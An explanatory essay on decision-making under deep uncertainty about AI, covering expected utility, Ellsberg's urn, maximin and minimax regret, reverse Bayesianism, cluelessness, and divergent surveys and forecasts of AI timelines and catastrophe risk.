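# Deep uncertainty and choosing among possible futures: should beliefs about what is likely guide action and advocacy?

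## What is deep uncertainty, and why does it apply to AI?

Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. Policy analysts use the term for problems such as planning a city's water supply, where a reservoir has to serve for decades and climate models give different projections of how much rain will reach it. Decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) are similar. Governments, companies and campaigners are choosing rules, investments and demands now, while researchers differ by decades on when machines will be able to do every human job, and by tens of percentage points on the chance of catastrophe. How beliefs about likelihood can help with such choices depends on what those beliefs are and when the standard theory of rational choice can use them.

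### From known odds to credences

A choice is easier when the odds are known, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about how likely each outcome is. For example, a £10 ticket might pay £50 if a fair die lands on six. The chance of winning is one in six, so the average return is about £8.33, and a person who keeps buying tickets will lose money.

Most choices don't come with known probabilities, as the roll of a die does. The organiser of a village fair has to decide whether to hold it outdoors or in a hall, and she can rely only on how strongly she expects rain. A credence is a person's degree of belief that something is true, expressed as a probability. Decision theory combines credences with values by multiplying an option's value in each possible future by the credence in that future and adding up the results. The total is the option's expected utility.

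EU(a) = p(s₁) × u(a, s₁) + p(s₂) × u(a, s₂) + … + p(sₙ) × u(a, sₙ)

Here *a* is the option, *s₁* to *sₙ* are the futures, *p* is the credence in each future, and *u* is how good the option would be in that future. A future is one way the world might go, described in enough detail to say how well each option would do in it. The standard theory recommends the option with the highest total.

Suppose the organiser rates a dry outdoor fair at 100, a wet one at 10, and the hall at 60 in any weather, and thinks there is a 30% chance of rain. The outdoor fair's expected score is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73, which beats the hall's 60. The hall becomes the better choice if she thinks the chance of rain is above four ninths, or about 44%. She therefore doesn't need an exact forecast, only to know whether the chance is above or below 44%. Two organisers with different estimates can still agree on whether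 to use the hall if both estimates are on the same side of that threshold.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), reserved the word "risk" for chances that people can measure, either by reasoning from symmetry, as with the die, or by counting past cases. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant proportion do, so the maker can record the breakages as an ordinary cost. Knight kept "uncertainty" for situations too different from one another to group and count, such as a manufacturer's decision to enlarge a factory. Later theorists, including Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, showed how to derive a probability even here, from the bets the manufacturer would accept. Rival decision rules differ on whether such a probability should carry as much weight as one based on a count of burst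 bottles.

Knight was concerned only with probabilities. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes (2003) for the American research organisation RAND, uses a broader definition. It calls uncertainty deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the models that describe how the main forces in a system interact, the probability distributions over the variables in those models, or the value of the possible outcomes. RAND's current statement, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, keeps these three parts almost unchanged. In the formula, models specify what an option leads to in each future, probabilities supply the *p*, and values supply the *u*.

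Because the definition uses "or", trouble with any one of the three is enough for deep uncertainty, and so is disagreement without ignorance. If five forecasters are each certain of a different date, the minister who consults them faces deep uncertainty, even though none of the five feels uncertain. RAND argues polemically that methods requiring a prediction before anyone may act make experts overconfident and the public distrustful. RAND has an interest in this claim because it develops and promotes the alternative methods, and predicting first works well when the numbers are good, as in the village fair example.

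Uncertainty about the future comes in degrees. Vincent Marchau, Warren Walker and colleagues (2019), in a collection also titled *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, describe four levels between complete certainty and total ignorance. At Level 1, a single forecast is enough, with some checking of what happens if it is slightly off. At Level 2, there are several possible futures with usable probabilities. At Level 3, there are a few plausible futures, but nobody can assign probabilities to them. Level 4 is deep uncertainty, which is divided into two kinds. In 4a, analysts can still bound the problem with a large number of plausible futures. In 4b, they know only that they do not know what could happen.

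An analyst at level 4a can list many possible futures but can't weight them by likelihood, while at level 4b the analyst can't fully trust the list either.

### Why nobody can finish the list of futures

The expected utility formula requires a table with options down the side, futures along the top and a value in every cell. The futures must be mutually exclusive, because if two overlap, the sum counts some possibilities twice. They must also be exhaustive, because if any possibility is left out, the credences add up to 1 over only part of what could happen. And each future must be specific enough for every option to have a value in it.

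A government deciding whether to require a licence for any company that trains an AI model above a certain size could sort possible futures by whether the pace of AI progress doubles within ten years. These two futures are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, but the division is nearly useless because licensing might do very well in some fast futures and badly in others. It would do well if the gains come from a few giant training runs that inspectors can find. It would do little if they come from running many copies of existing models, or if thieves copy a model and run it abroad. The government could therefore split the fast future by the source of the gains, then by who holds the models, then by whether other states also require licences. Twenty such yes-or-no questions yield 1,048,576 futures. A computer can work through that many, so the main obstacle is that nobody has thought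 of all the questions that matter.

Unawareness means having no thought at all of a future that could occur, as distinct from thinking it unlikely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes Moltbook, a social network whose members were more than a million AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). It went viral in late January 2026, before security researchers revealed exposed databases and found that people were directing most of the activity. An official drafting licence rules in 2020 would probably not have considered crowds of agents dealing with one another, let alone crowds of agents directed mostly by people. An official who is unaware of a future has not assigned it any credence, even a tiny one, so there is none to adjust. More effort would have lengthened the official's list of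 possible futures, but it could not have shown that the list was complete, because that would have required examining the futures missing from it.

The official could make the list of futures exhaustive by adding a last column headed "something else". Suppose the official gives it a credence of 0.1. On a scale from 0 to 100, the named futures together contribute 54 points to the expected utility of licensing and 50 to that of leaving companies alone, so licensing leads by 4. The last column adds 0.1 times the value of each option there, so licensing falls behind if it does more than 40 points worse than the alternative in the futures nobody has described. The official has no facts from which to work out whether it does. The official may assume that the two options do equally well there, which would cancel the column, but has no more reason to assume this than to deny it. The credence of 0.1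 is just as unsupported. Theories of growing awareness are attempts to specify how credences should change after someone thinks of a new future, so they would help the official only after that.

Savage conceded much of this. His *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which gave expected utility theory its best-known set of axioms, contrasts two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its limit, the first would require a person to choose a single policy for their whole life after considering every possible state of the world. Savage thought people could not do this even for a picnic or a game of chess. He therefore applied his theory to "small worlds", simplified problems that ignore most distinctions. Each state in a small world groups together many states of the full, or "grand", world, so a final outcome in the small world is still a gamble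 in the grand world. For example, the fair may stay dry but end in food poisoning. Savage had no general rule for choosing a good small world and left the choice to judgement and experience.

That concession matters very little for a village fair, because people have held thousands of fairs and know roughly what they can leave out. Nobody has that sort of experience with advanced AI, and the parties disagree about what can safely be left out.

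### How far forecasts of AI diverge

The difficulty described so far would arise for any long-range decision. With AI, people who study the subject also disagree about the futures they can describe, even about when they would happen. If they agreed, the difficulty might be harmless.

The broadest evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the October 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants. AI Impacts ran the newest round in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business news article, that round had 1,580 respondents after screening and a response rate of 10%, and its organisers think it under-represents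 staff of the leading AI companies. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, covers a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers from October 2026.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, is at the early end of the range of forecasts. On 10 November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the group's dates much earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agreed that the dates should move earlier but thought the change was too large.

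| Source | Date | What would have to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| Portfolio | December 2024 | Every task, as above | 50% by 2042 |
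| Portfolio | December 2024 | Every occupation, as above | 50% by 2098 |
| Playtech | 1–9 October 2026 | AGI (artificial general intelligence): a system performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training | 22.3% of respondents think it exists already, 24.3% expect it within two years, 3.9% think it impossible |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development |
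| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| thezvi | After 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, as above | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

The gap between 2027 and 2098 is partly a matter of definition, because the survey includes surgeons and truck drivers, while white-collar work leaves them out. But definitions can't explain all of the gap, and they explain little of the disagreement in the Cybernews poll, where respondents were given one definition and about a fifth thought the event had already happened.

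Each participant in the 2023 survey round gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047, so that date summarizes the answers of people who disagree. The researchers warn that the narrow band around it reflects the size of the sample and doesn't show that the participants were converging.

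The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, half of the participants were given probabilities and asked for years, while the other half were given years and asked for probabilities. For the question about every task, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made a bigger difference, putting the 50% date 69 years later in the 2023 round and 56 years later in the next. This is odd, because if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation could remain unautomated for another half-century. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they note that only the question about tasks told participants to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that the question about occupations came after a series of questions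 about particular jobs.

The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues contains two errors, though neither affects its main argument. Its explanation that the occupations question requires economic deployment as well as capability conflicts with the questionnaire, which included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." It also puts the effect of framing within a single definition at 10 to 15 years, slightly less than the 17 that Grace and colleagues found. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, which people then checked and revised, so it is safer to take its figures from the original surveys.

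Estimates of the chance of catastrophe vary even more than estimates of dates. Portfolio reported that in the December 2024 round, researchers put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 18.3% on average, with a median of 10%. When three versions of the question were pooled, 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. If a precaution is worth taking only when the chance is 10% or more, then by their own estimates about half of these researchers should favour it and half should oppose it. The village organisers could agree about the hall despite disagreeing about the rain, but here the disagreement about probability leads to disagreement about what to do.

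Averages don't show how widely estimates vary. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compares AI models with 1,321 AI researchers on one such question, the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, while the models' answers clustered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models may agree more closely only because they learned from much the same text, so their narrower range is not a reason to trust their answers more. In Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, a Swedish news report on a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematics professors put the risk of such a catastrophe before 2050 at 60–80%, others called it low, and a third group said too little is known to give an estimate, which is close to what Knight meant by uncertainty.

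### Disagreement about models and values

Sarma and colleagues doubt that people disagree about AI timelines and risk merely because they are looking at different evidence. If that were the reason, pooling the evidence would narrow the disagreement. But they write that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when definitions are held constant. This is their judgement on the literature, and they ran no experiment to test it, but something like a test case arose in autumn 2026.

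METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, and this was the largest reason for their move to 2027. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration and who leave AI's share open. Better AI should speed up progress further if AI is the cause, whereas progress will slow when spending does if spending is the cause. This is disagreement about models, the first part of RAND's definition.

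A similar dispute concerns AI systems' "time horizon", METR's measure of how long a task, in human working time, a system can complete at a given success rate. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that people strongly disagree about whether the time horizon will grow faster than exponentially as the resources behind AI increase, and that the answer can lead to "vastly different predictions". They added that it is also unclear what time horizon an AI system would need to be a fully automated programmer, or whether any finite one would be enough.

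The third part is disagreement about values, which better forecasting would not remove. Sarma and colleagues imagine a government official and a venture capitalist who accept identical forecasts but disagree because they weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. There are signs of this in the surveys. In the Cybernews poll, almost half of respondents expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be fairly good or very good, while nearly 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down.

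AI forecasters also lack the means that other fields use to correct their errors. Weather forecasters can check whether events they give a 20% chance happen a fifth of the time, but Sarma and colleagues find that AGI forecasters have no comparable record of resolved predictions. Tests of AI capability often stop distinguishing between the best systems within two years, because those systems reach the top score, and few outsiders check the most influential forecasting models. Even a sound forecast may not help an official decide what to do, because knowing that an event has a 20% chance gives little idea of whether a particular action would raise or lower that chance.

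### Are the trends regular enough to plan on?

Sarma and colleagues take seriously some evidence against deep uncertainty about AI. The supply of computing power follows from the economics of hardware. Large investments reflect informed bets by people who could lose their money. "Scaling laws", the measured relations between the resources used to build a model and its performance, have held with some regularity. Surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power give different dates for AGI, but the dates from all three have moved earlier.

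Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, examined whether AI capability arrives in sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks or rises gradually across many. They collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI output on over 6,000 text-based tasks, and found mostly gradual improvement. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models should complete most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard with 88–97% success by 2030. A planner who trusts this trend gets some warning, and may be closer to Level 2 than to Level 4 on the automation of office tasks.

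That seems a fair claim about the quantity they measured, but it is harder to draw conclusions about other quantities from it. Naam calculates from figures OpenAI and Google released about their own research work that, at an 80% success rate, AI handles internal tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave lengths 41 and 33 times greater. Each series may be smooth, but there is no agreed way to infer one from another, or to infer from any of them the consequences that a law or a campaign is about.

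The AI Futures Project's record gives some idea of how far a careful extrapolation can miss. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated programmer moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August, the group's most aggressive model-based forecast put the probability of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one its members inferred in November at less than 4%. One such miss does not refute a model, and the inferred speed-up is uncertain, since at the bottom of METR's range the whole acceleration, from every cause, would be only 1.3. But those inferences moved the group's forecasts by a year or more within a single season.

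Exponential growth also makes some large disagreements smaller than they look. Naam grants that a hundredfold gap between benchmark and workplace is only about seven doublings. At four months each, those would take a little over two years. But he argues that the gap is widening, because the time horizon in OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Progress could also be faster than the trend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a feedback loop in which each advance that speeds up AI research also makes the next one easier, so that decades of progress could happen in years. In a pilot study it cites, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median chance of 20% that progress in the next few years could compress the advances of 2018 to 2024 into two years. Superforecasters, generalists with strong records of prediction, gave 8%.

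## Should probabilities guide a choice when the possible futures cannot be listed?

An official who must choose a policy may hear that specialists give a sharp speed-up in AI progress a 20% chance, while superforecasters give it 8%. She could settle on one number, work with the whole range, or use a rule that needs no probabilities. The best-known argument for settling on one number is that anyone who chooses consistently already acts as if she had one.

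### How choices reveal credences

The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 that the bets a person will accept reveal her credences. If she would risk at most £1 to win £2 on a bill passing parliament, her credence that it will pass is one third. Savage's 1954 theorem extends this idea from single bets to the whole pattern of a person's choices.

Daniel Ellsberg set out the theorem's main conditions in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). The person can compare any two options, and her rankings are never circular. She rejects an option if a rival does at least as well in every future and better in one. Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize. Her choices also obey the sure-thing principle: if two options give the same result in some future, that result makes no difference to her choice between them. For example, if a traveller prefers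 the train to the bus, and neither runs when it snows, the chance of snow gives her no reason to switch.

Savage proved that if someone's preferences meet these conditions and a few more technical ones, there is exactly one probability function that, paired with a utility scale, makes her always prefer the option with the higher expected utility. Decision theorists call this a representation theorem. The theorem doesn't show that her probabilities are reasonable, since a person who acts as if AI progress is certain to stall can meet every condition, and so can one who acts as if catastrophe is certain next year.

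Suppose the official is choosing between three policies and has thought of three futures. The scores here are invented.

| Policy | Slow progress | Fast and safe | Fast and dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Balanced | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Slow down | 3 | 3 | 8 |

If her credences in the three futures are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, Accelerate has the highest expected utility, at 7.0, compared with 6.1 for Balanced and 4.0 for Slow down. If her credences are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, Balanced has the highest, at 5.7, compared with 5.5 for Slow down and 4.4 for Accelerate.

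Now suppose she says she has no idea how likely the dangerous future is, but picks Balanced over Accelerate. Balanced has the higher expected utility only if five times her credence in danger exceeds twice her credence in slow progress plus three times her credence in fast and safe progress. If she thinks the two harmless futures are equally likely, this requires a credence in danger above one third. A critic could tell her that she has used a probability anyway, and would do better to write it down so colleagues can challenge it. In *Cluelessness* (2026), a survey of a debate about long-run effects, Anthony DiGiovanni quotes Nate Soares making this argument: "when it comes time to act, we still have to cash out our uncertainty."

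But one choice can't show that she has a probability. As Ellsberg pointed out, she might be comparing only the worst outcomes, and Balanced's worst score is 5 while Accelerate's is 0. The critic can infer a probability only from a wider pattern of choices that meets Savage's conditions, and Ellsberg found a simple case in which many people's choices don't meet them.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are either black or yellow, in an undisclosed proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. A person chooses first between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

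| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg reported that people very often prefer bet I to II and bet IV to III. Each preference makes sense by itself, since exactly 30 balls win under I and exactly 60 under IV, while nobody knows how many win under the other two. But no single set of probabilities fits both preferences. Someone who prefers I to II must consider red more likely than black. Someone who prefers IV to III must consider black or yellow more likely than red or yellow, and so black more likely than red. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because the two bets in each pair pay the same if a yellow ball is drawn.

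In another version, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Most people would rather draw from the known urn whichever colour they are betting on, and many still would if it held only 49 winning balls. When people drew a small sample from the unknown urn and got equal numbers of each colour, they became only a little less reluctant to use it.

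Ellsberg gathered these answers under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", so they are weak evidence of how common the pattern is, although he cited an almost identical experiment by John Chipman that supported them. A number of careful people kept to their choices after he had shown them the conflict, which matters more to the question of how people *should* choose. Savage was among them when Ellsberg last tested him. Others, including the economist Paul Samuelson, followed Savage's axioms. This doesn't refute the axioms, because people can persist in a mistake, but it makes it harder to claim that everyone would accept them on reflection.

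Ellsberg thought people were responding to "ambiguity", meaning how little their information supports any estimate. He imagined a defender of Savage objecting that the estimate already includes the bad possibilities, so giving them extra weight counts them twice. Someone who does give them extra weight replies that she knows how little information her estimate rests on. She would bet pennies on it, but for higher stakes she also wants to know how badly she could do if it is wrong. Ellsberg admitted that her reasoning was not uniquely compelling, and thought the same of the arguments against it.

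He expected ambiguity to be high when evidence is scarce, unreliable or conflicting, or when people's expectations differ widely, and gave the results of research and development as an example. Existential risk from AI fits this description, with estimates ranging from 0% to 70%. Some philosophers conclude that when the evidence doesn't support a single probability function, the official should have imprecise credences, represented by a set of probability functions. For Ellsberg's urn, every function in the set gives red a probability of one third, while the probability of black ranges from zero to two thirds across the set.

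### Rules for choosing without one set of probabilities

If the official gives up a single probability function, she also gives up a single expected utility for each policy and needs another way to choose. Maximin uses no probabilities. It recommends the option whose worst score is highest:

maximin: choose *a* to maximise [ minimum over *s* of u(a, s) ]

Minimax regret also does without probabilities. Regret is the gap, in a given future, between how well a policy does and how well the best available policy would have done. The rule recommends the option whose largest regret is smallest:

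R(a, s) = [ maximum over *b* of u(b, s) ] − u(a, s)

minimax regret: choose *a* to minimise [ maximum over *s* of R(a, s) ]

In the slow future, for example, Accelerate does best, with 8, so Balanced has a regret of 2 and Slow down has a regret of 5.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), took a set *C* of probability functions and gave each option its lowest expected utility over that set:

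maxmin expected utility: choose *a* to maximise [ minimum over *p* in *C* of Σ p(s) × u(a, s) ]

Their set must also contain every weighted average of its functions. The official, who hesitates between two sets of credences, can ignore these averages because an option's lowest expected utility always occurs at one end of the range.

| Rule | Accelerate | Balanced | Slow down | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
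| Expected utility, credences 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 4.0 | Accelerate |
| Expected utility, credences 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.5 | Balanced |
| Maximin: worst score | 0 | 5 | 3 | Balanced |
| Minimax regret: largest regret | 8 | 3 | 7 | Balanced |
| Maxmin expected utility over both sets of credences | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.0 | Balanced |

Only maxmin expected utility also explains the choices from Ellsberg's urn. If utility rises linearly with money, the lowest expected values of bets I to IV are about $33, $0, $33 and $67, so the rule ranks I above II and IV above III. Maximin ranks the bets in each pair equally because every bet can pay nothing, and minimax regret does the same because every bet has the same largest regret.

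Gilboa and Schmeidler proved a representation theorem too. Their conditions include a complete and transitive ranking and a dislike of uncertainty, meaning that someone who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one, since the mixture may hedge one against the other. They don't require full independence, only that mixing both options with the same guaranteed outcome doesn't change the preference between them. So a person can be consistent in their sense without a single probability function. The argument that consistency requires a single function depends on the sure-thing principle, which the people who chose I and IV rejected.

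Each rule has drawbacks. Maximin ignores any evidence about likelihood. If Balanced scored 2.9 in the dangerous future instead of 5, maximin would recommend Slow down even to an official who thought the dangerous future had a one-in-a-million chance. Adding an option that minimax regret doesn't recommend can change which of the other options it does recommend. Suppose a lobbyist proposes a subsidy that scores 15 in the slow future and 0 in the others. The largest regrets become 8 for Accelerate, 9 for Balanced, 12 for Slow down and 10 for the subsidy, so minimax regret now recommends Accelerate instead of Balanced.

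Maxmin expected utility uses whatever evidence has gone into the set, but judges each option by the function that is worst for it, however implausible. Ellsberg had suggested a compromise:

index(a) = ρ × [ expected utility on the best estimate ] + (1 − ρ) × [ lowest expected utility over the set ]

Here *ρ* is the official's confidence in her best estimate, from 0 to 1. If she estimates the probabilities as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the index favours Balanced when *ρ* is below about 0.59 and Accelerate when it is above. She no longer has to commit to one set of probabilities, but she must put a number on her confidence.

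### When the list was missing a future

Suppose Balanced is a licensing scheme. After the official has finished her table, a colleague suggests that licences could leave one company with the only powerful models, which it could use to take over the government. In that future, Accelerate scores 3, because rival companies could resist. Balanced scores −6. Slow down scores 6, because no company has models that powerful.

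The worst scores are now 0 for Accelerate, −6 for Balanced and 3 for Slow down, so maximin switches from Balanced to Slow down. The largest regrets are 8, 12 and 7, so minimax regret makes the same switch. Neither rule depends on how likely the takeover is. Both rules protected the official only against dangers she had already listed, though they had seemed cautious. They also give a lot of power to whoever extends the list, since a lobbyist could reverse the recommendation again by describing a future in which Slow down scores −20.

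The official had never considered the takeover before her colleague mentioned it, so ordinary Bayesian learning doesn't cover what she should do next. Bayes's rule is for revising credences when she learns that something she had already considered is true.

Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for this case. When a new possibility appears, the person makes room for it but keeps the ratios between her old probabilities. If *P* gives her credences before and *P⁺* gives them after, then for any two of the old, mutually exclusive possibilities *A* and *B*:

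P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

If the official gives the takeover a credence of 0.1, her other credences shrink from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18, keeping the same ratio. The rule gives no reason for choosing 0.1, and for some starting credences the best option depends on that number. With starting credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, Accelerate stays best until the credence in the takeover reaches 50%. With 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, Slow down overtakes Balanced at about 1.6%. Under maxmin expected utility over both sets of credences, Balanced is best until the credence in the takeover reaches about 12%.

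Learning of a new possibility can reasonably change the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones, although it often has no bearing on them, which is why keeping the old ratios looks like common sense. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson give cases where the ratios change in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021). In one, someone sees their partner, who was supposed to be working late, enter their best friend's house, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party, which the person had not considered. It now seems more likely than before, relative to an affair, that the partner and the best friend are merely close friends, and the person is not irrational to change that ratio.

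The same thing can happen when no possibility was missing and the person only divides the old ones more finely. A filmgoer knows that tonight's film is in French or German and is a thriller or a comedy. She then realises that the language could be easy or hard. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose a film with easy language. She associates easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely relative to a comedy. Likewise, an official who thinks for the first time about a company misusing its models might revise the relative odds of the safe and dangerous futures already in her table.

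A defender of reverse Bayesianism can split such cases into two steps: an increase in awareness that keeps the ratios, then ordinary learning that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as artificial, because nothing happens between the steps that could count as new evidence. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Joe Roussos (2024) responds to related counterexamples by Anna Mahtani with a different division. He argues that a theory must first specify how the person's set of possibilities changes, and only then how her credences extend to the new set. That may save a version of the rule, but the rule would still help the official only after her colleague has spoken.

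### Cluelessness about long-run effects

The takeover was one consequence the official had overlooked. Some philosophers argue that anyone who wants to do the most good overall faces the same difficulty with nearly everything they do. Johann Kühberger, for example, reportedly said that he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when both were boys. The rescue was good when he did it, but it may have led to the deaths of millions.

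Small acts have long-run effects as well. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves describes someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. The delay changes when other people arrive at places and whom they meet. Eventually it changes when a couple conceives, and so which child they have. The effects of helping the old lady then include the lives of that child and its descendants.

These effects don't fade over time, and we can't expect the good and bad ones to cancel out. If each effect adds or subtracts one unit at random, the typical size of the total after *n* effects grows with the square root of *n*, so after ten thousand effects it is about a hundred units, much more than the good of helping one person across a road. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady leads to a better history than walking past.

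Greaves doesn't think the unforeseeable effects of helping the old lady should trouble the helper. For every disaster that might follow from helping, an equally likely one might follow from walking past, so these effects cancel out *in expectation*, even though they won't in fact. This argument relies on a principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal credence when the evidence doesn't favour any of them. James Lenman had objected that such principles contradict themselves. If all someone knows about a book is that its cover has one colour, the principle seems to give "red" a credence of one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but a lower credence if each colour is a separate option. Greaves thinks indifference is still safe in cases like the old lady's, which she calls simple. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes her distinction between simple and complex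 cases and argues that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she thinks.

In complex cases, we have reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and no clear way to weigh them. Andreas Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, compares two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children at about $7,500 each. The Against Malaria Foundation pays about $4.50 to buy and distribute a bed net, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that it saves a young child's life for about $4,500. The second looks far better on these figures, but saving lives may also raise or lower the future population, and a larger population may be good or bad. Charity from abroad may also have political effects that are hard to measure. Mogensen thinks that assigning a precise probability to each of these possibilities would radically understate how uncertain they are.

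He therefore represents the donor's beliefs by a set of probability functions and combines it with the maximality rule, which forbids an option only if some single rival has higher expected utility on every function in the set. On the official's original table, Balanced beats Slow down on both sets of credences, so the rule forbids Slow down. Accelerate and Balanced each win on one, so she may choose either. If she adds the takeover at a credence of 0.1 and keeps the old ratios, the rule no longer forbids anything:

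| Starting credences, with 0.1 then given to the takeover | Accelerate | Balanced | Slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.60 | 4.89 | 4.20 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 4.26 | 4.53 | 5.55 |

Balanced is now permissible even though it comes first on neither line, nor on any average of the two. Mogensen considers this the main fault of maximality. A "liberal" rule, which permits only options that are best on at least one function, would exclude Balanced. But he thinks the alternatives to maximality have problems too. Maxmin expected utility would recommend Balanced, because its lowest figure, 4.53, is higher than the other options' lowest figures, 4.26 and 4.20. So the official's choice of rule can matter as much as her beliefs.

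Mogensen argues that, once indirect effects count, bed nets do more good than wishes according to some probability functions in a reasonable donor's set, and less good according to others. Someone who cares only about the total good therefore need not prefer either charity to the other.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, makes a stronger version of the argument. The paper proposes an expected value that allows for futures nobody has thought of, and argues that it is too imprecise to rank any two strategies. DiGiovanni's 2026 survey states the argument in three premises. First, to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, a person must have reason to think that an idealised version of herself, able to add up all the consequences, would find it better. Second, if her understanding of the consequences is too coarse, she can't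 tell what that idealised self would find. Third, everyone's understanding of effects across the whole future is too coarse. These premises imply that concern for the total good gives no reason to prefer any action to any other.

William MacAskill replies that a person who doesn't know whether the unknown effects favour an action or count against it should treat them as cancelling out. DiGiovanni answers that they aren't symmetrical, because every new consideration is some evidence about those still undiscovered. A reader objected that one could then adjust for that evidence. But the evidence may support several different adjustments at once, and DiGiovanni sees no principled way to combine them. For example, the takeover counts against licensing, but it could also suggest that people tend to overlook ways governments lose control, which might favour some other kind of regulation.

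Gregory Lewis argues that because forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, their guesses about which actions do more good should also be worth something. But that track record gives only limited support to such guesses, because geopolitical questions resolve within a few years, while nobody will ever score a judgement about the total effects of bed nets.

Richard Ngo objects that the argument proves too much, because people overlook possibilities in ordinary decisions too and aren't clueless about those. DiGiovanni replies that we are clueless about a decision when the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing detail. The test is reasonable, but it makes cluelessness a matter of degree. We aren't clueless about a village fair and probably are about the fate of the cosmos, while the effects of an AI law on one country over twenty years are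 somewhere in between.

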